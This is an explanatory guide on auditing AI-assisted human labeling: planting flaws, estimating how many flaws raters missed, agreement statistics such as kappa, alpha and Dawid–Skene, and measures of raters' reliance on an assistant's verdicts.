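Planting flaws by hand is slow, and since 2025 researchers have increasingly had AI models write them. The models' first attempts are often too easy to spot. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with Anthropic's model Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and had to start again because AI reviewers found nearly all of the first batch. Litvak got harder errors by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples of obvious model-written bugs, including a variable with the value "bug introduction". The paper's remedy is to train a model to write only the changed lines instead of the whole faulty program.

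Grading planted flaws by severity shows at what level a reviewer starts to miss them. Zubeldia and colleagues had AI models plant 357 errors at three levels of severity, and a program checked each edit before they accepted it. A subtle citation error misquoted a figure slightly, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. On the astrophysics papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught about 80% of numerical errors but only 18% of citation errors. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors.

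Even subtle flaws may not resemble naturally occurring ones if a model wrote them on purpose. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate and accidental bugs in *BugPilot*. In some runs, they told an AI agent to break existing software. In others, they asked it to add a feature and kept the result if the change happened to break one of the software's tests. The accidental bugs were spread across types much like human developers' bugs, whereas the deliberate ones clustered in a few types. The accidental bugs were also harder for two of the three models to repair. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, fixed 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones.

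The accidental bugs were also unrealistic because the changes that introduced them affected 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for a standard collection of real bugs. The method also depends on software tests to reveal bugs, and no such tests exist for essays or medical answers. For these, an operation can collect mistakes that experts have confirmed and plant similar ones in other answers, although these will again be modeled on mistakes that somebody noticed.

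Mixing planted and natural flaws in the same item lets an auditor directly compare how often raters catch each kind. *Tricky²* (2026) used GPT-5 and a smaller open model to add one bug at a time to programs that already contained human bugs, and recorded the type and position of each added bug. An auditor could give raters these programs to make that comparison.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

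Operations can use seeded flaws to estimate how many natural flaws raters have missed. Suppose an operation plants S flaws and raters find s of them. Their catch rate is s/S. If they catch natural flaws at the same rate and find n of those, the total number of natural flaws N satisfies n = N × s/S, so

N = n × S / s.

If raters find 70 of 100 planted flaws and 140 natural ones, their catch rate is 70% and the estimated total of natural flaws is 140 / 0.7 = 200, which leaves about 60 unfound.

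Because the 100 planted flaws are only a sample, catching 70 of them is compatible with a true catch rate between about 60% and 79%, which puts the total between roughly 180 and 230. The larger uncertainty is whether raters catch natural flaws as often as planted ones, and planting more flaws doesn't reduce it.

| True catch rate for natural flaws | Natural flaws in total | Still undetected after raters find 140 |
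|---|---|---|
| 90% | 156 | 16 |
| 70%, as for planted flaws | 200 | 60 |
| 50% | 280 | 140 |
| 30% | 467 | 327 |

If raters catch only half of the natural flaws, 140 remain, more than twice the estimate. The operation's records would look identical in all four rows. Planted flaws that are too obvious make the labels look cleaner than they are. Planted flaws that are harder to catch than natural ones, like those in the CriticGPT study, make the labels look worse than they are.

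The estimate of 200 also depends on all 140 reported natural flaws being real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83%) that an AI checker had found in published AI papers. If only 83% of the 140 flaws were real, the estimated total would fall from 200 to about 166. The same checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and the paper concludes that it probably undercounted the natural ones.

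Estimating the detection rate separately for each type of flaw removes part of the mismatch between planted and natural flaws. Suppose raters found 45 of 50 planted simple slips and 25 of 50 planted conceptual errors, which is still 70 out of 100 overall. If the 140 natural flaws they found were 40 slips and 100 conceptual errors, the estimated total is 40/0.9 + 100/0.5 = 244. Raters therefore missed an estimated 104 flaws, rather than the 60 estimated from the overall 70% rate.

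Litvak considers the same correction for research papers but explains why it fails for types of error that reviewers never catch. If reviewers catch a tenth of some type of error, one can assume that there are ten times as many as they found. If they catch none, they also find no natural examples, and the formula divides zero by zero. Seven of his 100 planted errors, all deletions, were missed by all 11 AI systems, so the data can't show whether natural omissions of that kind are common or rare.

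### Estimating from two readers

A different method needs no planted flaws. Two people read the same items separately, and the operation compares their findings. Suppose reader A finds a flaws, reader B finds b, and m flaws appear on both lists. If the readers work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, A should find the same share of B's flaws as of all flaws. This means that m/b = a/N, and therefore

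N = a × b / m.

Biologists use this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to estimate the size of animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. *Context Engineering* (2026) notes that Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the operation has to record which flaws each reader found as well as how many.

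Suppose there are 100 flaws and two readers, A and B, each find 60. If the readers are independent, B will find 60% of A's 60 flaws, for an overlap of 36. The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is correct. Together the readers have found 60 + 60 − 36 = 84 flaws, so by this estimate about 16 remain.

Now suppose both readers see the same AI critique, which leads them to many of the same flaws. Each still finds 60, but the overlap rises to 54. The estimated total falls to 60 × 60 / 54 = 67, although there are 100 flaws. Together the readers have found only 66 different flaws, fewer than they found without the critique, but the operation would conclude that they had missed one when they had missed 34.

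Even weak dependence between samples can make them seem to miss less than they do. In a simulation from *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), the chance that one sample captured an individual rose from 50% to 60% if another sample had captured it. Three samples together missed 12.5% of the population, but a method that assumed independence estimated that they missed 4.6%.

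More readers make the estimate steadier. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable results. But extra readers don't help much if they all see the same critique. To preserve some independence, an operation can have at least one person read without the assistant or, as Tufano and colleagues suggest, withhold the critique until everyone has recorded their own findings.

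Planted flaws can also measure the dependence between readers, because the true number of flaws is known. If two readers each find 60 of 100 planted flaws and share 54, the overlap is 1.5 times the 36 expected if they were independent. Multiplying the estimate for natural flaws by 1.5 corrects for this dependence, and would bring the 67 above back to 100. The correction is only valid if the critique steers readers toward natural flaws as strongly as toward planted ones. It also can't reveal flaws that neither the assistant nor any reader can see.

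### What fake threats do to vigilance

The calculations so far assume that planting flaws doesn't change how raters work. Airport security has the longest experience with this question. X-ray systems at many airports insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that it makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever receive, and measures their performance. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few fake threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

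Threats are made less rare because people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers who rarely see a target look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the change is that they are more reluctant to report a target.

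Something similar could happen to raters as AI assistants improve. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. The assistant in the running example is wrong on 10% of items. People in these experiments looked for objects in pictures, so the results don't show how large the effect would be for someone checking an argument or a program.

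Planting more targets does not reliably stop raters from missing rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested. Only one, interrupting the normal work with bursts of frequent targets and feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In the breast-screening study, inserting cases with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

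In the running example, planting flaws could make the labels worse by making raters more suspicious. The raters might overturn 40% of the assistant's 1,000 wrong verdicts instead of 30%, but also 7% of its 9,000 right ones instead of 5%. They would score better on the planted flaws, but they would spoil 180 more labels while fixing only 100 more.

Frequent planting can also inflate raters' measured catch rate. If 2% of answers contain a natural flaw and the operation plants one in another 10%, raters see a flaw in about 12% of answers. Their catch rate may drop when the planting stops and flaws become rarer. An operation should therefore plant flaws at a steady rate and avoid using results from a short, intensive test to judge labels produced at other times.

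Recognizable fakes are another problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners examine 600 images from their own airport with fake threats projected into them. Weighted to match normal operation, 34% of the images had a visible defect, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws appeared in 65% of the images in which the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it was inside a bag. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of fake threats overall. The researchers argue that the system still serves its purpose because most images look realistic, but they warn that screeners might learn to search for signs of projection instead of weapons. Raters could similarly learn to look for clumsy edits in an otherwise fluent answer.

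### Removing the flaws before delivery

Every planted flaw has to be removed afterward, or it may be mistaken for a real one. Schneier on Security's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006) explains that airport screening software normally flashes "This is a test" shortly after showing a fake threat. In April 2006, a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but nothing happened. AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* reports that officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours.

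The people who run the system can make the same mistake. In December 2004, stored training images of weapons appeared while other bags were going through the scanner, and the false alarms led to evacuations at Chicago Midway and two other airports. The authorities first blamed the software, but then found that screeners had not logged off properly at a shift change, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Says Screener Goof Caused Evacuation at Chicago Midway* (2004).

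A planted flaw left in training data triggers no alert. If an operation plants flaws in 500 answers and raters catch 30% of them, the other 350 faulty answers are labeled as acceptable. The operation should therefore edit only a copy of each answer, give the copy its own identifier, and keep a register of all copies outside the raters' tool. Before delivery, a program can check the finished batch against the register and block it if any altered copy remains.

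When the operation plants a flaw in an answer, the original answer needs a new label because the rater judged a different text. Relabeling is easier to overlook when the flaw is in a critique, because the answer is unchanged and its label looks valid. But the rater may have rejected a good answer because they believed a planted false claim, or approved a bad one because a comment had been deleted. The operation has to withdraw these labels too and have someone else judge the answer with the original critique.

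## Agreement between raters who share an assistant

Unlike gold items and planted flaws, agreement between raters can be measured without knowing the correct answers in advance. It is evidence of accuracy only because people who judge separately seldom make the same mistake. When one assistant advises all the raters, they are no longer judging separately, so that reason no longer applies.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

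Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, the operation averages it over all pairs. Some of this agreement is luck, since two people who flipped coins on a yes-or-no question would match half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is percent agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. To find C, the operation multiplies the two raters' rates of using each label and adds the products. If one rater calls 30% of answers flawed and the other 10%, C is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

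Suppose two raters work independently on yes-or-no items, each is right 80% of the time, and the correct answer is yes for half the items. Both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Each says yes half the time, so the agreement expected by chance (C) is 0.5 and kappa is 0.36.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreements. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

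α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha takes chance from the pooled labels of all raters, so it comes out slightly lower than kappa when one rater is stricter than another. In the example just given it is also about 0.36. Alpha can handle any number of raters, items that some raters skipped, and numerical scales. On a seven-point scale, the usual version squares the distance between two scores, so a 1 against a 7 counts 36 times as much as a 6 against a 7.

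Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, report that researchers typically treat an alpha above 0.8 as strong and one near 0.6 as acceptable. The two raters in the example would fail by that standard, yet a majority vote of five such raters would be right on 94% of items. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue more generally that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

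### Rare labels

Kappa can be low for accurate raters when one label is rare. Suppose 5% of answers are flawed, and two independent raters are each right on 90% of flawed answers and 90% of acceptable ones. They agree on 82% of items, the same as if half the answers were flawed. But because each rater calls 86% of answers acceptable, chance agreement is 0.76 instead of 0.50, and kappa is 0.25 instead of 0.64. Passonneau and Carpenter get a negative kappa for the same case because they mistakenly use the raters' 90% accuracy as their agreement rate.

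According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. That paper recommends a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. In the example, AC1 is 0.76. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* presents a scenario in which kappa is negative although the observers mostly agree, while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement.

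The lower figure is sometimes more useful. When one rater in the example calls an answer flawed, the other agrees only 36% of the time, compared with 90% for "acceptable". About two thirds of the "flawed" labels are false alarms. If the operation uses the labels to find flawed answers, kappa's low value is a fair warning. Reporting agreement separately for each label shows the problem directly and also prevents misleading comparisons between projects where flaws are common and projects where they are rare.

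### Following agreement by rater, item type and week

Passonneau and Carpenter report that leaders of language dataset projects usually have several people label the same sample, revise the guidelines until agreement is high enough, and then have one person label each remaining item. They add that project leaders have paid little attention to whether the sample resembles the rest. An operation can track agreement throughout a project by continuing to send a random share of items to two people.

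Per-rater agreement is the average of one rater's agreement with each person who labeled the same items. A rater whose average is far below the others' may be careless or may be the only one reading closely, so an expert should review the disputed items before anyone acts on the number. Breakdowns by item type are also useful because overall agreement depends on the mix of work. If raters agree on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and easy items make up 80% of the work, overall agreement is 88%. If the share of easy items drops to 60%, overall agreement falls to 81%, even though the raters judge items the same way as before. In a survey chapter, Artstein shows how a single coefficient can hide such differences between items and between people, and recommends using agreement to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a labeling scheme.

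Weekly agreement figures are noisy. If two raters share 100 items in a week and agree on 68 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 77% for their agreement and from 0.18 to 0.54 for kappa. Small week-to-week changes therefore mean little. A large rise in the week when an operation introduces or updates its assistant deserves as much attention as a large fall.

Inel and colleagues add two measures to a scorecard of this kind: how widely the answers to each item are spread, and how many raters a task needs. To find the number of raters, they draw random panels of each size 100 times and look for the smallest size at which agreement hardly varies. They also propose repeating the whole collection later, or with different people, to see whether the labels are stable. A second round with the same assistant would be a poor test, because many of the first round's mistakes would recur.

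### What shared advice does to the numbers

If the two raters who were each right on 80% of items both copied an assistant that was also right on 80%, their kappa would rise from 0.36 to 1, but their accuracy would not change.

Few raters copy all of the assistant's verdicts, but partial reliance has a similar effect. The table compares the raters in the running example, who keep 95% of the assistant's correct verdicts and overturn 30% of its wrong ones, with equally accurate raters who don't share an assistant. It assumes that half the answers are flawed and that raters who see the same verdict decide independently whether to accept it.

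| | Raters who share the assistant | Independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Agreement between two raters | 87.3% | 79.6% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Items on which both are wrong | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Wrong labels among those they agree on | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 91.5% | 98.7% |

The raters who share an assistant agree more, but their majority verdicts are less accurate. Adding more of these raters doesn't help. Three raters also reach 91.5%, and the accuracy of a very large panel would fall to 90%, the same as the assistant's, because seven in ten raters accept each of the assistant's mistakes and outvote the rest.

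The loss can also be put as a number of raters. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two raters, then n raters carry about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the running example ρ is about 0.37, so five raters are worth two. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to panels of AI judges. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. They caution that this number describes how precise an average is, and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an even lower value for another panel.

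Shared errors can also make one AI system look better than another when the evidence is thin. Hossain and colleagues took panels of 100 pairs of answers, with ten votes on each pair, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In 28% of the panels for one type of question, the preference was significant when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but not when they counted each pair once. A company that uses assisted raters to compare two chatbots should likewise count each item once instead of counting every vote.

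Giving each rater a different assistant may not restore independence, because leading models tend to fail on the same items. In the same study, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of pairs, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Across six leading models, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but this would give some raters a less accurate assistant.

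### The Dawid–Skene model

Operations that collect several labels per item often combine them with a statistical model instead of a simple majority vote. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. The labeling company Toloka includes the method in its software, according to its documentation page *DawidSkene*.

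The model has two sets of unknown quantities. One is how common each true label is. The other is a table for each rater, giving the probability of every label the rater might choose for each possible true label. If these were known, Bayes's rule would give the probability that an item's true label is k:

P(k | labels) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × θ_2(k, y_2) × …,

where π_k is the share of items whose true label is k, y_j is the label that rater j gave, and θ_j(k, y_j) is the probability that rater j gives that label when the truth is k.

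Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example of what this adds to voting. In it, adapted here to chatbot answers, 20% of answers are flawed and three raters judge one answer.

| | Calls a flawed answer flawed | Calls an acceptable answer flawed | Verdict on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Flawed |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Flawed |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | Acceptable |

For "flawed", the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. For "acceptable", it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives an 11% chance that the answer is flawed, although two of the three raters said it was. The chance is low because flaws are uncommon, those two raters raise many false alarms, and the third rarely misses a flaw.

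Nobody knows the tables at the start, so the method estimates them in a loop that Dawid and Skene call slow but sure. It usually begins by treating the majority label of each item as probably right. It then scores every rater against these provisional answers to fill in the tables, and uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

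Using a model to infer the true label can work well when raters are independent. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels per item from online workers, who chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. For most items the model assigned high certainty to one sense, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much. But the model calculates that certainty by multiplying the raters' probabilities together, which assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another for any given true label.

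Shared advice breaks the assumption that raters are independent. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time on a balanced task and all say "flawed", the formula gives a 98.5% probability that they are right, or 99.9% with five raters. If they all copied one assistant that is right 80% of the time, the probability is 80% in both cases.

The loop can also rank the raters in the wrong order. If four raters copy an assistant that is right on 80% of items, and a fifth works alone and is right on 90%, the majority label is always the assistant's. The loop scores the raters against that label, so the four copiers appear to make no errors, while the fifth appears to be right on only 74% of items. Recalculating the answers changes nothing, because the four copiers' perfect scores let them outweigh the fifth rater on every item. The model then ranks the best rater last and treats every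 mistake the assistant made as certainly correct.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that this kind of failure can persist however many judges vote. Even if every judge is better than random, a method that assumes judges are independent can keep making a fixed share of errors, because it counts their shared errors as strong evidence. Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how much they tend to vote alike. The simpler version is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundant judges. The alternative outperformed the standard methods on three real tasks with six AI judges.

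An operation that supplies the assistant stores the verdict each rater saw, which those researchers did not have. It can extend the tables so that a rater's error rate depends on the assistant's verdict as well as the true label. Agreement that only repeats the verdict then counts as little evidence about the true label. This works only if some raters sometimes judge for themselves, because labels that are all copied contain no information beyond the assistant's verdicts.

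### What happened when raters saw the same suggestions

The problem predates chatbots. In the early 1990s, annotators working on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labeled English, agreed on 92.8% of words when they labeled parts of speech from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The project's researchers also judged the corrected labels better, and many later projects copied the method.

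*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested that conclusion with five trained students and 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student corrected a human's labels and two others each corrected the output of a different program. The programs were about equally accurate when measured against the human-based labels, but each appeared to make half as many part-of-speech errors when measured against corrections of its own output. Another student, who compared the versions without knowing their origin, preferred the human-based labels in 57% to 64% of the disputes, so here the shared starting point had made the labels worse.

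The damage was concentrated where the two programs had disagreed. When a student had approved an output that differed from the other program's, the judge preferred the human version in 74% to 85% of cases. When the two outputs matched, the judge preferred each version about equally often. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review items on which several programs agree and label the others from scratch. This is reasonable if the programs make different errors, but that isn't guaranteed with today's leading language models.

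*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* is the most extensive experiment with a modern assistant. Its 410 raters, recruited online, made more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main part, they read 200 quotes about health and vaccination during the pandemic and marked which of 20 themes each one mentioned, such as trust in a community organization. Five people labeled each quote. One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list under the quote, as the same list labeled as AI-generated, or as options already highlighted in the form.

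Raters took longer with suggestions than without them. Unassisted raters averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 to 79 for those with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 for those with Llama 3.1's. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. But assisted raters said they understood the task better and felt more confident.

The raters' labels moved much closer to the model's when they saw its suggestions. Without help, a majority of the five raters chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. Among raters who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five raters chose rose from 8% to up to 38%, the figure when options were highlighted. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing health decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which would change what a health department concluded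 from the conversations.

The shift also inflated the score of the model that had made the suggestions. The researchers used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds labels the raters didn't choose or misses labels they did. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against unassisted raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. On one theme, health education and support, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

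Raters failed 11.6% of the comprehension checks, with no significant difference between groups. We can't tell from the experiment whether the assisted labels were worse, because the themes are open to interpretation and there was no answer key. The raters also weren't specialists, who might resist suggestions more. But the experiment does show that raters who understand a task can converge on a model's interpretation of it.

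Explanations may have a similar effect even on judgments that people later make alone. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people wrote and revised instructions for a language model that rated the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. Everyone then rated 50 other tweets by hand. The average kappa was 0.333 between people who had read the model's explanations and 0.193 between those who hadn't. Yet the instructions became more accurate, measured against each person's own ratings, for only 2 of the 8 people with explanations, compared with 7 of the 12 without. The groups were very small and not fully random, since two people chose not to have explanations and the researchers counted them in the group without.

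### The unassisted arm

To find out how much of its agreement comes from the assistant, an operation needs some labels that the assistant couldn't have influenced. It can have two people label each item in a random sample without help, then compare the result with another random sample that two people labeled with the assistant. The instructions, pay and mix of items should be the same for both samples. Comparing how often each label occurs is as useful as comparing kappa, because it can reveal a shift like the one from 4 quotes to 19.

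Two sets of labels can stay independent after review. In a second experiment, Berzak and colleagues had two students label the same 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, then had two others each check one version without seeing the other version. Agreement on parts of speech rose from 94.8% to 95.7%, and the rise could not have come from a common source.

Another option is to record every rater's first judgment before showing the assistant's label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled what texts in several languages reveal about their writers, did this because annotators might anchor on the model's output. The model's advice still caught some labels that people had overlooked. If the operation locks the first label and stores the final one separately, it can calculate agreement before and after advice on the same items. This takes extra time on every item, and raters who know that advice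 is coming may put less thought into their first answer. Comparing their first answers with those of a small group that has no assistant would show whether they do.

If items were assigned at random to assisted and unassisted raters, and the gap in agreement between the two groups is larger than sampling error, the assistant changed the labels, but the gap doesn't show whether it improved them. Suppose unassisted raters are right on 80% of a balanced two-label task and agree on 68% of items, while assisted raters agree on 85%. The assisted raters may have become more accurate and still make their errors independently, in which case they are right on about 92% of items. They may also be only as accurate as before, if both follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time on the same 53% of items and label the rest as they did without it. If that assistant is right only 70% of the time, their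 accuracy has dropped to about 75%.

Equal agreement in the two arms doesn't rule out harm from the assistant either. Raters whose own accuracy had slipped to 70%, and who both followed an equally weak assistant on about a quarter of the items, would also agree on 68%. To separate these cases, the operation needs reference labels for some items in each arm, set by experts who haven't seen the assistant's verdicts. Knowing how often each rater accepts wrong verdicts would also help explain a gap.

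The unassisted arm has to be large enough to show a difference. With 200 doubly labeled items in each arm, the margin of error for the gap is about 8 percentage points, enough to detect a rise in agreement from 68% to 85% but not one from 68% to 73%. Raters in this arm must also work without AI. Some may consult their own chatbots, which an operation can look for with agreement scores that correct for known AI labels. *Prompting in the Dark* suggests that an assistant's influence can also persist after people stop using it, because its participants rated the final tweets without help and those who had read explanations still agreed more. Raters who use an assistant for most of the week may keep applying its standards when they work without it, so at least some of the arm's items should go to raters who have never used it.

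### When raters may reasonably differ

Low agreement doesn't always need fixing. The participants in *Prompting in the Dark* had an average kappa of only 0.25 with one another because they differed about how positive a tweet was, and the researchers had chosen the task because people disagree on it. Inel and colleagues note that a low alpha can result from a subjective task as well as from poor guidelines or unsuitable raters, and that a majority vote may discard valid answers given by only a few people.

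Having the same raters label the same items again after some weeks can help tell these causes apart. Raters who repeat their earlier answers but differ from one another probably hold different views or read the guidelines differently. Those who contradict themselves are more likely to be guessing or tired. The second round has to be unassisted, since an assistant would make both kinds of rater look consistent.

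An assistant can erase legitimate differences between raters, and this can go unnoticed because higher agreement makes the audit look better. For preference labels, it also changes what a reward model learns. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 70% of raters prefer one answer, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If a shared suggestion raises the figure to 95%, the gap becomes 2.94, more than three times as large, although the raters have learned nothing new about the answers. The reward model would then treat a matter of taste as if raters nearly all agreed on it. An operation can avoid this by collecting first judgments without the assistant on items where raters can legitimately differ, and by delivering every rater's label instead of a single combined one.

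## Measuring how far raters follow the assistant

An operation that stores its assistant's verdicts can easily count how often each rater accepts them. As the running example showed, this follow rate is of little use by itself. If the assistant is right on 90% of items, a perfect rater follows it on 90%. A rater who overrules it on a random 10% of items has the same follow rate but is right on only 82%.

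Researchers still often report the follow rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice, eight of which report it under the name "agreement fraction." Raees and Papangelis conclude that it can't show whether people were right to accept the advice.

### Rates that need a reference label

To tell good reliance from bad, an operation needs four records for each item: the rater's first answer (given before any advice), the assistant's verdict, the rater's final answer, and a reference label. The table adds first answers to 1,000 items from the running example. The assistant is right on 900 of these items, and the rater's first answer is right on 800.

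| First answer | Assistant's verdict | Items | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 740 | 740 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 115 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates are the undercorrection and overcorrection rates of Beck and colleagues under other names. Here the rater accepts (30 + 40) / 100 = 70% of wrong verdicts and rejects 45 / 900 = 5% of right ones. A third rate also uses the first answers:

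switch rate = first answers changed to match the assistant / first answers that differed from it = (115 + 30) / (160 + 60) = 66%.

The switch rate shows how persuasive the assistant is. Like the follow rate, it doesn't depend on who was right. Some studies divide by all items instead, which gives a much lower figure (14.5% here). Two switch rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

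The over-reliance rate of 70% combines two problems. On 30 items, the rater had the right answer and gave it up. On the other 40, the rater had already made the same mistake as the assistant, which only confirmed it. Changing how the assistant presents its verdicts might help with the first problem, but fixing the second requires better training or a more skilled rater.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a two-part measure that isolates the assistant's influence:

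- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice = 115 / 160 = 72%
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice = 30 / 60 = 50%

An ideal rater would score 100% on both. The measure leaves out every item on which the rater's first answer matches the assistant's verdict, because a rater who keeps such an answer could be relying on either the assistant or their own judgment. This makes sense for studying influence, but in this example it excludes 780 of the 1,000 items, including 40 on which the rater and the assistant make the same mistake. Those 40 labels are still wrong, so an operation that uses the measure should report them separately.

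The measure also needs a lot of data. Relative self-reliance rests on only 60 of the 1,000 items, so its margin of error is about ±13 percentage points. Stratifying the gold items by whether the assistant is right yields more of these rare cases from the same number of items.

For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift toward the AI's answer:

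weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

A rater who first scores an answer 2 out of 7, sees the assistant's score of 6, and settles on 5 has a weight of advice of 3/4, because the rater moved three of the four points between the two scores. Judging whether that shift was good or bad requires a reference label.

Without first answers, an operation can still calculate the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, but it can't tell whether the assistant changed anyone's mind. However, earlier research that Jain and colleagues review found that people over-rely less when they must decide before seeing the AI's decision. A two-step test, which collects first answers, may therefore underestimate over-reliance in normal work, where raters see the verdict from the start. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step procedure. The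 alternative is an unassisted arm, which the Google DeepMind experiment used.

### Stubbornness can look like good judgment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict on each, and could then change their answer. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right half the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

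People who saw only the verdict mostly kept their first answers, whether or not the AI's advice was good. They switched 28.1% of the time when the AI contradicted a right answer (a relative self-reliance of 71.9%) and 29.6% of the time when it contradicted a wrong one (their relative AI reliance). The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but people rejected good advice almost as often, which suggests otherwise.

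The difference between those two switch rates, which equals relative AI reliance plus relative self-reliance minus 1, indicates judgment better than either measure alone. It was 1.5 percentage points for people who saw only the verdict and 8.3 points for people who also saw the highlighted words, compared with 22 points for the rater in the table. The highlighting may have helped a little, but the evidence for its effect on relative AI reliance was borderline (p = 0.05), and neither group became significantly more accurate than it had been without advice.

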